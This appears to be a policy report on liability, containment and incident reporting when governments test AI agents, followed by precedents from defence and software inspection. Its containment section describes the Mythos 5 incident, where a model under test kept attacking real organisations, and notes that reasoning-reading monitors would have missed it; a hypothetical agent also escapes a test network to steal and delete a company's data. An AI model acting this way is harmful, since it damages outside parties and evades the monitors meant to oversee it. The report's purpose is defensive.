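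A binding access agreement between AISI and a Californian developer looks commercial, since private evaluators sign similar ones, so the developer could probably sue AISI over it in an American court. A stranger whose computers were damaged by an AI agent during a test would have more difficulty. American law removes a foreign government's immunity for this kind of wrong only if all of it took place in the United States. In 2017 a US appeals court rejected an American's claim that Ethiopia had infected his computer with spyware from abroad on that ground.

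Contractors have less protection. In 2021 another US appeals court refused immunity to NSO Group, an Israeli spyware company that had argued it was acting for foreign governments. A testing contractor may therefore be the only member of the test team that an American victim can sue in US courts.

### Why officials can't sign an open-ended indemnity

An indemnity is a promise to cover someone else's losses. A developer has good reason to ask the government for one, because the tester often wants the safeguards removed and then decides what the model will attempt. However, officials often have no power to grant an indemnity.

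In the United States, the Antideficiency Act bars federal officials from committing money that Congress has not provided. An indemnity with no upper limit could cost more than Congress has provided, so signing one breaks the Act unless another law allows it. A deliberate violation can lead to two years in prison. Federal procurement rules also make uncapped indemnities unenforceable when they appear in the standard terms of software agencies buy. Congress has allowed exceptions, including for unusually hazardous defence work, but an AI institute could not grant itself one.

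Under the Treasury's rulebook, *Managing Public Money*, a British department needs Treasury consent to take on an unusual contingent liability, which is a promise to pay if something goes wrong. If the liability exceeds £300,000, the department must normally also tell Parliament at least 14 sitting days beforehand. That is more than three weeks, or much longer over the summer, so AISI could not wait for a developer to offer it a model before starting the process. It would do better to get one standard clause approved and use it for every test.

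The Treasury will want to know the most that a promise to cover damage could cost. Nobody can give a sensible figure for an agent with open access to the internet. If the agent can reach only a closed network, the worst case may be little more than damage to the developer's own equipment.

### Other ways to divide the cost

The usual alternative is a cap, under which each side pays for harm it causes up to a fixed sum that its finance department can budget for. The cap only determines how the parties split the cost between them, so a victim can still claim the full amount.

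Each side can also agree to bear its own losses and not to sue the other, as the partners in the International Space Station have done. This works well for losses such as a crashed server or wasted staff time, because both sides accepted those risks, but badly for harm to outsiders, who did not accept them.

Governments rarely buy insurance, since they can usually absorb losses more cheaply themselves, but they can require their contractors to have it. The policies need careful wording, because since 2023 the Lloyd's insurance market has required standalone cyber policies to exclude some state-backed attacks. If the exclusion is broad, a contractor's insurer might argue that it applies to damage from a government's test, and the victim's insurer could argue the same.

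Legal protections for good-faith testing help a tester who attacks a model without its developer's permission, but they do little for one whose agent breaks into an unrelated company, which can still sue. *Ignore Safety Directions. Violate the CFAA?*, by Albert, Penney and Siva Kumar, describes a call by 23 AI experts to protect researchers who test AI systems in good faith. The US Justice Department already has a policy, adopted in 2022, of not prosecuting good-faith security research under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. That policy covers only research designed to avoid harm, so a tester that ignored obvious precautions might not qualify.

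### A German company's claim

Suppose AISI tests a model that runs on its developer's servers in Virginia. A contractor in London built the simulated network for the test and left a route to the internet open. The model uses that route to reach a logistics company in Hamburg, copies its customer records and deletes its delivery schedules. The company loses €4 million.

| Whom the company could sue | Where | Main difficulty |
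|---|---|---|
| The British government | Germany | State immunity |
| The British government | England | Proving negligence; the Crown may not answer for an independent contractor's mistake |
| The contractor | England or Germany | It may not have €4 million |
| The developer | Germany or the United States | AISI chose the task, and the contractor left the route open |

AISI is part of a government department, so a claim against it is a claim against the British government. In a German court, Britain would claim immunity. A 1972 European convention, which binds both countries, removes immunity for physical damage only if the person who caused it was in Germany at the time, and AISI's staff were in London. The company could argue that the test was not an act of state power, because private firms run similar tests. Britain would answer that AISI was assessing a threat to national security.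 The outcome is hard to predict, and even if the company won, it might not be able to collect by seizing British government property.

The company would probably sue the developer in Germany, where the damage occurred, because the developer has money, has no immunity and agreed to switch off its filters. German law would probably govern the claim. German courts have treated deleting data as property damage, so the company should recover the cost of the lost schedules more easily than the cost of the copied records. If several parties share the blame, German law lets the victim collect the full damages from one of them, which must then recover the others' shares from them.

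If American officials had taken part in the test, the company would have little chance of getting compensation from the US government. The United States could claim immunity in Germany, and the American law that allows negligence claims against the federal government excludes injuries suffered abroad.

Now suppose the developer has to pay the full €4 million, and a court would put 75% of the blame on AISI and its contractor together. The access agreement determines who bears the loss in the end. In the table, AISI is assumed to be liable to the developer for its contractor's mistakes.

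| Term in the agreement | British government | Contractor's insurer | Developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing agreed | €3 million, if the developer can enforce its claim | – | €1 million |
| Open-ended indemnity from AISI | €4 million | – | – |
| AISI's liability capped at €1 million | €1 million | – | €3 million |
| Same cap, plus €2 million of contractor's insurance | €1 million | €2 million | €1 million |
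| Each side bears its own loss, including outsiders' claims | – | – | €4 million |

The cap with insurance is the best of these. It matches the court's view of who was to blame, and the British government knows beforehand the most it could owe the developer. The agreement should also have contained the following:

- A list of the systems the agent may touch, and the name of the party that controls the internet connection. The other party should check that connection before the first run.
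- A rule that each side answers for the settings it chose. The developer answers if it supplies a different configuration from the one agreed, and AISI answers for its contractors.
- No cap for deliberate misuse.
- A promise that Britain will meet an outsider's undisputed losses promptly, up to a fixed sum and without admitting liability. Treasury rules allow such payments, with approval for unusual ones.
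- A duty to show the victim's investigators the relevant part of the run's records.
- A court or arbitrator to settle disputes between AISI and the developer, with Britain agreeing not to claim immunity from it.

Not every victim will sue. Hugging Face's chief executive has no plans to, according to Independent Tribune's *When AI goes rogue*. But his company depends on good relations with AI developers. A company that doesn't, such as a logistics company in Hamburg, would have less reason to avoid a lawsuit.

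### Containing the agent and reporting an accident

The easiest way to limit liability is to keep the agent off other people's systems. In October 2026, the American agencies NIST, NSA and CISA published ten voluntary practices for this in *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response*. They advise testers to give agents as little access as the task allows, to let them reach only approved addresses where possible, and to send all traffic through a monitored gateway. Testers should also expect agents to find and exploit configuration mistakes often.

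Some specialists want tests to have controlled access to the open internet, because a sealed test may understate what a real attacker could do. The Next Web (2026) notes that this would reverse a generation of practice. AISI now requires staff to justify internet access for each test. If agents need access only to download tools, copies of the common tools on the closed network would be enough.

Written instructions are useful, but they can't be relied on to stop a model. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Securing AI testing environments*, published in November, warns against relying only on prompts or a model's own safeguards. Anthropic's experiments support this. When its researchers replayed the Mythos 5 incident with clearer signs that the targets were real, the model kept attacking until the evidence was unambiguous. The Australian guidance also recommends passwords and access keys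 that expire quickly and that staff can cancel immediately. An agent should never have access to a working payment card or an employee's email account.

Monitoring has to cover network traffic as well as what the model writes. Anthropic tested new monitors that read a model's reasoning after the event and found that they would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because they relied on that reasoning and also treated the internet as simulated. An unexpected connection to a company in Hamburg, visible in the network traffic, is harder to dismiss as part of a simulation.

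The tester and the developer each need to be able to stop a run without asking the other, and they should rehearse doing so. The developer can close the account, and the tester can cut the network and isolate the machines. Neither step removes code that the agent has already left on someone else's computer, so they should also agree in advance who will find it and ask for its removal.

The tester should tell the developer within an hour, because other testers may be running the same model. Victims should be told within 24 hours of discovery, even if the facts are incomplete. Anthropic identified its first three incidents on a Friday and notified the organisations on the Monday. The two it reached had noticed nothing. European companies that learn of a breach generally have 72 hours to report a loss of personal data, and many important businesses have 24 hours to warn the cybersecurity authorities.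 A developer that has signed the EU's Code of Practice has five days to tell the AI Office about a serious cybersecurity breach involving its model.

Britain may make some reporting compulsory. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) says that the government will consider how to identify and report serious AI incidents and near misses under the regime created by the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. In Muncaster's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* (2026), Carla Baker of the security company Palo Alto Networks objects that compulsory reporting will achieve little unless operators can see what their agents are doing in real time. She cites the Australian portal, where detection and disclosure took months.

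A tester may also not know whom to call. Anthropic was still trying to reach the third organisation when it published its account, a week after identifying the incident. The test plan should therefore include an emergency contact at the national cyber agency of each country where an agent could plausibly do damage. In the Hamburg case that would be Germany's Federal Office for Information Security, which could pass on the warning.

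## What defence technology sharing shows

Governments shared dangerous technology with each other, and inspected products they had not made, long before anyone tested an AI model. The United States gives Britain nuclear weapons data, sells allies a fighter aircraft but keeps its source code, and lets some allies receive arms without a licence. Britain spent more than a decade inspecting Chinese telecoms equipment. Britain and Norway have tested ways to check a nuclear warhead without revealing its design. These arrangements show what owners of sensitive technology will share, what they hold back, whom they allow to inspect it and what tends to go wrong.

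### Nuclear secrets between allies

The United States cut Britain off from its nuclear weapons work in 1946, although British scientists had helped to build the first bombs. It resumed sharing in 1958, the year after Britain tested its own hydrogen bomb, under the Mutual Defence Agreement, which is still in force. The U.S. Department of Energy's *The U.S.-U.K. Mutual Defense Agreement* (2024) describes it as the most comprehensive agreement of its kind between the United States and any country, and reports ten amendments.

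The two countries exchange weapons data, nuclear materials and submarine reactor technology. They do not transfer complete nuclear weapons or control over them, according to the UK Ministry of Defence's *Explanatory Memorandum on the Amendment to the Agreement*. The latest amendment, printed in the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *Amendment to the Agreement* (2024), lets the country that owns a secret decide whether the other needs it to improve its weapons. The owner also applies internal checks before sending anything. After more than sixty years, Britain has a permanent channel for requests but no right to any particular secret. A treaty on AI testing probably wouldn't give governments that right either.

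Several of the agreement's terms would be useful in AI testing.

- A country may pass information to a third country if the owner authorises it, or if the owner has already given that country the same information. Under such a rule, AISI could discuss a finding with Canada once CAISI had sent it there, without asking again.
- The United States must protect British OFFICIAL-SENSITIVE information under agreed procedures. This deals with the mismatch in markings between the two countries' classification systems.
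- The country that receives information or equipment gives up its own claims for damage, except claims under a contract. Until 2024 Britain had to indemnify the United States for harm caused by submarine reactor parts once they had left American territory. A waiver of this kind needs no open-ended promise to pay.

The rule on publication would suit AISI less well. Both governments review anything derived from shared information before either publishes it, so either could delay a report.

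Little is publicly known about what has gone wrong, because the exchanges are secret. One known weakness was that some provisions had to be renewed, recently every ten years, or they would expire. The 2024 amendment made them permanent, after President Biden determined that it posed no unreasonable risk to American security (White House, *Amendment to the Agreement*, 2024). Seven British members of Parliament objected that the extension broke both countries' duties under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, according to the Arms Control Association's *UK, U.S. Seek Indefinite Extension of Nuclear Cooperation Pact*. The two governments settle disputes only by talking to each other, so Britain could not go to a court or arbitrator if the United States stopped sharing.

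The most useful part of this precedent may be that Britain showed it could build the weapons without American help before it regained access in 1958. AISI cannot build a rival to the leading models, but it can find weaknesses that developers and American agencies have missed, which gives them a reason to keep it involved.

### An aircraft whose owners cannot see its code

Several allies helped pay for the F-35, an American fighter aircraft, and wanted its source code so they could adapt it. The Pentagon's policy was never to share the source code of its weapons. In 2014 the programme's director announced a compromise, according to Studeri's *Eglin getting two new F-35 labs*. The United States would keep the code, but partners would get laboratories where they could write their own mission data.

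Mission data files help the F-35 recognise, locate and counter threats such as enemy radar. A country can therefore change what its aircraft look for without seeing or altering the software that reads the files. Australia, Britain and Canada share a laboratory at Eglin Air Force Base in Florida, and Japan is among the customers of another in California. The United States has its own laboratory, and the way other countries are grouped generally reflects how much access each group has (SLDinfo's *Software Upgradeability and the F-35 Global Enterprise* (2019)).

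The three partners develop and check their own files at Eglin, and in 2024 they turned the laboratory into a military squadron (Lockheed Martin's *Allies Strengthen F-35 Mission Data Partnership* (2024)). But they still depend on the United States. American security rules reserve some functions for US citizens, according to the 350th Spectrum Warfare Wing's *F-35 PSC*. The laboratory also needs upgrades when the aircraft changes. Jennings (2023) reported that the Pentagon had hired Lockheed Martin, the aircraft's maker, to bring the laboratory to full capability for a newer version of the aircraft.

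The host can also end the arrangement. The United States removed Turkey from the F-35 programme in 2019 after Turkey bought a Russian air defence system.

An AI version of this arrangement would put AISI's staff in a permanent laboratory in the United States, where American staff would load the weights. AISI would bring its own questions, testing software and fine-tuning examples, which would be the equivalent of mission data. It would get deeper access than most API users and could keep the same equipment and staff for each new model. But American export orders would still apply to the British staff, and the hosts might see AISI's questions.

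### Arms licences and the AUKUS exemption

Under the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), American companies need the State Department's approval to export arms and military know-how. The ITAR are separate from the Commerce Department's rules, which Lutnick used against Anthropic. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Arms Transfer Restrictions and AUKUS Cooperation* (2026) describes two main routes for a sale. The American government can sell to another government, in which case the ITAR do not apply, or a company can sell directly under a licence.

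A company that wants to provide help rather than goods usually needs a technical assistance agreement, a contract approved by the State Department that sets out what help the company will give and to whom. General-purpose AI models are not on the State Department's list of arms, so a test would not normally need such an agreement. But the practice shows how strictly a government can control expertise.

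In one example, the Australian defence department hires an American company for advice on secret electronic equipment. Australia supplies all the information, and the company exports no hardware or data. The company may still need a technical assistance agreement if its advice is classified, because the State Department also controls the use of American expertise (U.S. Department of State's *International Traffic in Arms Regulations* (2025)). If the United States applied this approach to AI, a developer's engineer might need approval to help AISI interpret its own test results.

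Australia, Britain and the United States formed the AUKUS partnership in 2021 to supply Australia with nuclear-powered submarines and to develop other military technology together. Congress later ordered a licence exemption for the two allies, provided their export controls were comparable to America's. Since 1 September 2024, approved organisations in the three countries have been able to send each other many arms and technical data without an ITAR licence.

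Technologies on an excluded list still require other approval. The State Department checked three months of licence requests for Australia and Britain and estimated that the list would exclude about 18% of them. MarineLink reports a different measure, that 70% of previously controlled American defence exports to Australia became licence-free. Neither figure measures how much the excluded items matter, though both make the exemption look generous. The excluded items include submarine technology, which is central to AUKUS. A researcher quoted in Export Compliance Daily's *AUKUS Nations Should Exempt More Tech From Trade Controls, Researcher Says* (2025) complained that the controls could determine whether an Australian technician may even look at that technology.

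Companies disagreed about the list from the start. One industry official was surprised at how narrow it was, and another called it "longer than we would like" (Export Compliance Daily (2024)). A year later, a British member of Parliament said companies were telling him, "There may be an approved list, but we still cannot really do anything" (Export Compliance Daily's *AUKUS ITAR Reform May Be Losing Momentum, UK Parliament Hears* (2025)).

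By the end of 2025, more than 700 British and Australian organisations had enrolled, although one respondent told the State Department that enrolment was slow and burdensome. Enrolment is also a poor measure of use, as in August 2026 the two defence departments were still urging companies to use exemptions "rather than defaulting to licence applications", in the Australian Department of Defence's *Utilising the AUKUS licence-free environment to support projects under AUKUS [and GWEO]* (2026). Companies may prefer a licence because an official has then confirmed that the export is legal, whereas a company that uses an exemption must judge this itself and takes the blame if it is wrong.

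In April 2026 the House of Commons Defence Committee found that AUKUS cooperation on new technology had "failed to deliver on its promise" (Sky News, *UK's landmark defence pact with US and Australia is under threat*, 2026). Licensing is unlikely to be the only reason. Beyond the Vote's *8th Report* (2026), a summary of the committee's findings, also lists weak political leadership and obstacles to moving staff between countries. Classified technology also needs a separate Pentagon decision. Officials told the congressional watchdog GAO (2026) that they had completed 26 of 33 planned reforms to that process by May.

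A government that wants a similar exemption for AI tests should expect some of the same difficulties.

- The United States would probably exclude the most capable models, which are the ones a foreign tester most needs. Licences for excluded AUKUS technology took 16.6 days on average, more than half of a 30-day testing window.
- One unapproved participant makes a transfer ineligible. British government departments qualify for the AUKUS exemption without enrolling, so AISI would, but its contractors would have to enrol before a test.
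- Washington may ask for something in return. Australia tightened its own export controls, and many people there worry that it has copied the problems of the American system, according to the United States Studies Centre's *Assessing defence trade control reforms in Australia and the United States*. Britain might have to control exports of its own AI models.
- Washington can narrow an exemption. It did this to Canada in 1999 because of unauthorised exports and re-exports, and expanded the exemption again in 2001 after Canada had improved its controls.

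### Huawei's inspection centre in Britain

The Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) opened in Banbury, Oxfordshire, in November 2010. British telephone companies were using equipment from Huawei, a Chinese company, and the government wanted to know whether the equipment put the country's networks at risk. Huawei owned the centre and supplied it with source code and equipment.

The British government limited Huawei's influence in other ways. The centre's staff, 39 people at the end of 2020, needed the same clearance as British intelligence officers. GCHQ led the appointment of senior managers, and its cyber agency, the NCSC, approved the programme of work. From 2014 an oversight board supervised the centre, chaired by the head of the NCSC with a Huawei executive as deputy. If the board could not agree, GCHQ made the final decision. Each year the government paid security-cleared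 auditors from Ernst & Young to check that Huawei's headquarters was not interfering.

These controls seem to have worked, because the centre published findings very damaging to its owner. In 2018 it completed 42 evaluations and reported several hundred vulnerabilities and other problems. *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2019* (2019) found "serious and systematic defects" in Huawei's engineering. The NCSC did not think Chinese state interference had caused the defects.

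The inspectors also could not confirm that the code they were reading matched the software on the equipment. Programmers write source code, and a build process turns it into the binary files that the equipment runs. To check a binary, inspectors repeat the build and compare the results. Huawei's process made this extremely difficult. Its build machines contained leftovers from earlier work, and some of its tools could produce different results from the same code. Components with the same version number sometimes differed significantly.

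Huawei and the inspectors produced a repeatable build for one product, but no British operator could use that version because it was incompatible with the other software in their networks. By 2020, ten years after the British authorities first demanded proper version control, Huawei had provided eight builds that met the NCSC's requirements.

A fingerprint makes the equivalent check much easier for model weights, but the filters and tools around the model also need orderly records. A match does not show that the product is safe, as the oversight board pointed out about Huawei's code.

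The inspectors also had legal and contractual problems. American trade sanctions on Huawei in 2019 also covered the centre and reduced its output. In November 2020 Huawei moved the centre into a new company that was not on the sanctions list. The HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2021* (2021) describes this as the only way to keep it running. Further American restrictions made the NCSC doubt that it could still vouch for some products, and it advised operators to stop buying them. The United States therefore disrupted a British inspection of Chinese equipment without being a party to the arrangement. In the same year, a contractual matter limited how freely the NCSC could choose which products the centre examined.

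The public later learned less about the oversight of Huawei. City AM's *Dorries blamed as Huawei watchdog report goes unpublished for two years* reported that the government had published no annual report from the oversight board since 2021. The government has since closed the board and replaced it with internal arrangements (TelcoTitans' *UK government shutters Huawei oversight committee despite continued presence*).

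The Banbury centre suggests that a developer could pay for a testing laboratory, and even own it, without controlling the findings. The government would have to choose the managers, vet the staff and decide which models to test. AISI would also do well to copy the centre's annual audit of independence. But the centre was much better at finding faults than at getting them fixed. Huawei rejected a report on its build problems in 2016, and the problems remained in 2018. The board saw no overall improvement in the quality of Huawei's products during 2020, although the company fixed the individual vulnerabilities reported that year.

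### Microsoft's source code

In January 2003 Microsoft began letting selected governments read the source code of Windows. NATO and a Russian agency were among the first participants, according to Redmond Channel Partner's *Microsoft Opens Source Code to Some Governments* (2003). The programme included code for some beta versions, so governments could examine those products before general release. Officials could also visit the company's headquarters for a week or two.

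Microsoft chose which governments could review its source code. About 60 qualified in 2004, mainly because their laws would discourage them from taking the company's intellectual property (Redmond Channel Partner's *Government Source Code Review Program Expanded to Office* (2004)). Today, Microsoft offers selected code through a read-only website and runs four "Transparency Centers" for deeper inspection. Agencies usually have to study the code online before they visit a centre (Microsoft), which makes better use of their time there. AI developers could similarly give testers documents and an ordinary account before a short visit.

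Governments have published little about what they found in Microsoft's code, so it is hard to judge how useful the programme has been. They may have found few flaws, reported flaws privately, or kept them for spying.

Many observers thought Microsoft wanted to stop governments from switching to open-source software, which anyone can inspect. AI developers face a similar threat from models with public weights, which gives government buyers more bargaining power.

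### Answering one question about a warhead

If a country promises to dismantle a nuclear warhead, inspectors will want to confirm that the object they are shown is a real warhead. A radiation detector can help, but its readings could reveal the warhead's design. An information barrier is a sealed device meant to prevent this. It compares the detector's readings with agreed criteria and shows only a pass or a fail, for example with a green or red light.

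Britain and Norway began the first joint work on this problem between a country with nuclear weapons and one without, according to Hoibraten (2011). The Non-Proliferation Treaty bars Britain from helping Norway acquire nuclear weapons, so Britain had to keep design information from Norwegian inspectors even though the two countries are allies. In the trials they swapped roles, with Norway playing the nuclear state and Britain the inspector, and a radioactive cobalt source stood in for the weapon material.

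In December 2008 the teams negotiated what the inspectors could see, and visited the site. In June 2009 the British team inspected a mock dismantlement in Norway, where the two countries first field-tested their jointly designed devices (UK-Norway Initiative (2010)). They kept working on the technology, on rules for escorted visits and on how inspectors gain confidence in a result (UK-Norway Initiative's *The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative* (2015)).

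The host fears that the device will store or transmit secrets, and the inspector fears that the host has rigged it to show a pass. The inspector can't take the device home afterwards to check, because it might still contain the readings. One remedy is to build several identical devices and choose among them at random.

Suppose there are ten devices. After the host has handled all of them, the inspector picks one for the measurement and takes five of the others home to examine. If the host has rigged one device, the inspector has a 10% chance of using it. If the host has rigged two, the chance of using a rigged device rises to 20%, but the inspector will often find the other one, so the chance of using a rigged device without detecting the tampering is about 9%. With three rigged devices, it is 5%. These figures assume that the examination always finds the tampering.

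An AI tester could use the same method with a set of identical servers to check for physical tampering that attestation might miss. This would be affordable for a model that fits on one server but probably not for one that needs a large cluster.

A secure enclave can also act as an information barrier. For example, the tester and developer might agree that it will reveal only whether the model answers at least 60 of 100 secret questions correctly. They should fix the threshold beforehand and limit the number of runs, because a tester who could keep changing the threshold could work out the exact score from seven yes-or-no answers.

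This would suit two countries that distrust each other and want to check that a model stays below an agreed limit. It is much less useful for finding unexpected dangers, because someone has to think of the question in advance. A developer that receives only a "no" also doesn't learn what to fix.

Information barriers for warheads have so far been used only in research and exercises. Participants in a later multinational exercise thought the technology offered a way forward but that tough challenges remained (IPNDV's *Walkthrough Exercise Summary*). Britain and the United States have also worked on the problem together, and could study it in more depth because the Mutual Defence Agreement lets them exchange classified weapons data (U.S. Department of Energy, 2017). AISI and CAISI could likewise develop a sealed test using secrets they already share, then offer it to countries they trust less.

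### The precedents compared

| Precedent | Shared | Held back | Who could inspect or use it | Main problem | What carries over to AI tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual Defence Agreement | Weapons data, materials, reactor technology | Complete weapons; any secret the owner declines to release | The two governments and people they authorise | No outside remedy if sharing stops | Rules for onward sharing, markings and damage |
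| F-35 | The aircraft; means to write mission data | Source code | Partners' staff, in laboratories in the United States | Dependence on the host | The tester brings questions and training examples; the developer keeps the weights |
| Technical assistance agreements | Specified help | Help outside the agreement | Approved recipients | Even advice can need approval | Settle early what engineers may explain |
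| AUKUS exemption | Many arms and technical data | Listed technologies, including submarine technology | Government departments and approved organisations | Some of the most important items still need approval | Approve contractors before a test |
| Huawei centre | Source code and equipment | Nothing by design, but the code often could not be matched to products | Vetted staff of a Huawei-owned centre | Slow repairs; outside sanctions | The company pays, while the government vets staff and chooses the work |
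| Microsoft's programme | Selected source code, including some beta versions | The right to change the code | Governments that Microsoft accepts | Little public evidence of results | Inspection before release, without a treaty |
| UK–Norway trials | A pass or fail | The detector's readings | Joint teams | Tested only in exercises | Sealed tests with a fixed question |

### How far the comparison holds

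AI models differ from most military technology in ways that could make these precedents misleading. A thief can copy a model's weights in minutes, which is impossible with a submarine. Developers can change a model every week and, as private companies, can refuse to take part in testing. No treaty covers the testing of their models.

Software inspection faced most of these problems too. Source code is even easier to copy than weights, because the files are smaller, and Huawei kept releasing new versions. Yet Huawei and Microsoft both opened their code without a treaty, largely because they wanted to keep selling to the countries concerned. A government therefore does not have to wait for a treaty before it can inspect a foreign company's product.

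Microsoft's experience is a weaker guide to the risk of theft. In February 2004 part of the Windows source code leaked onto the internet, apparently from a partner company, yet Microsoft extended its programme to Office seven months later. A thief had to study the code to find a flaw, which Microsoft could then fix with an update. A stolen AI model is useful as it stands, and the developer cannot update the thief's copy. This favours bringing foreign staff to the technology, as the F-35 programme does, over sending copies abroad.

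The pace of change is also a bigger problem for AI. The Huawei centre aimed to examine each relevant product at least once every two years, and its 38 staff completed 42 evaluations in a year. An AI tester working at that pace could not have kept up with the five models that Anthropic and OpenAI released in September 2026. The tester could save time by examining how the developer trains, records and approves new versions instead of testing each one in full. The British inspectors similarly decided that rebuilding Huawei's build process was a better use of effort than matching one product after another.

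Software inspectors could read the code and, with enough skill and time, work out what it would do. Nobody can do that with a model of a trillion weights, so AI testers have to run it. The Huawei centre's staff had to protect a company's secrets, but they did not have to stop the equipment they were inspecting from attacking someone else. The centre is therefore a better guide to ownership, vetting and oversight than to the test itself.
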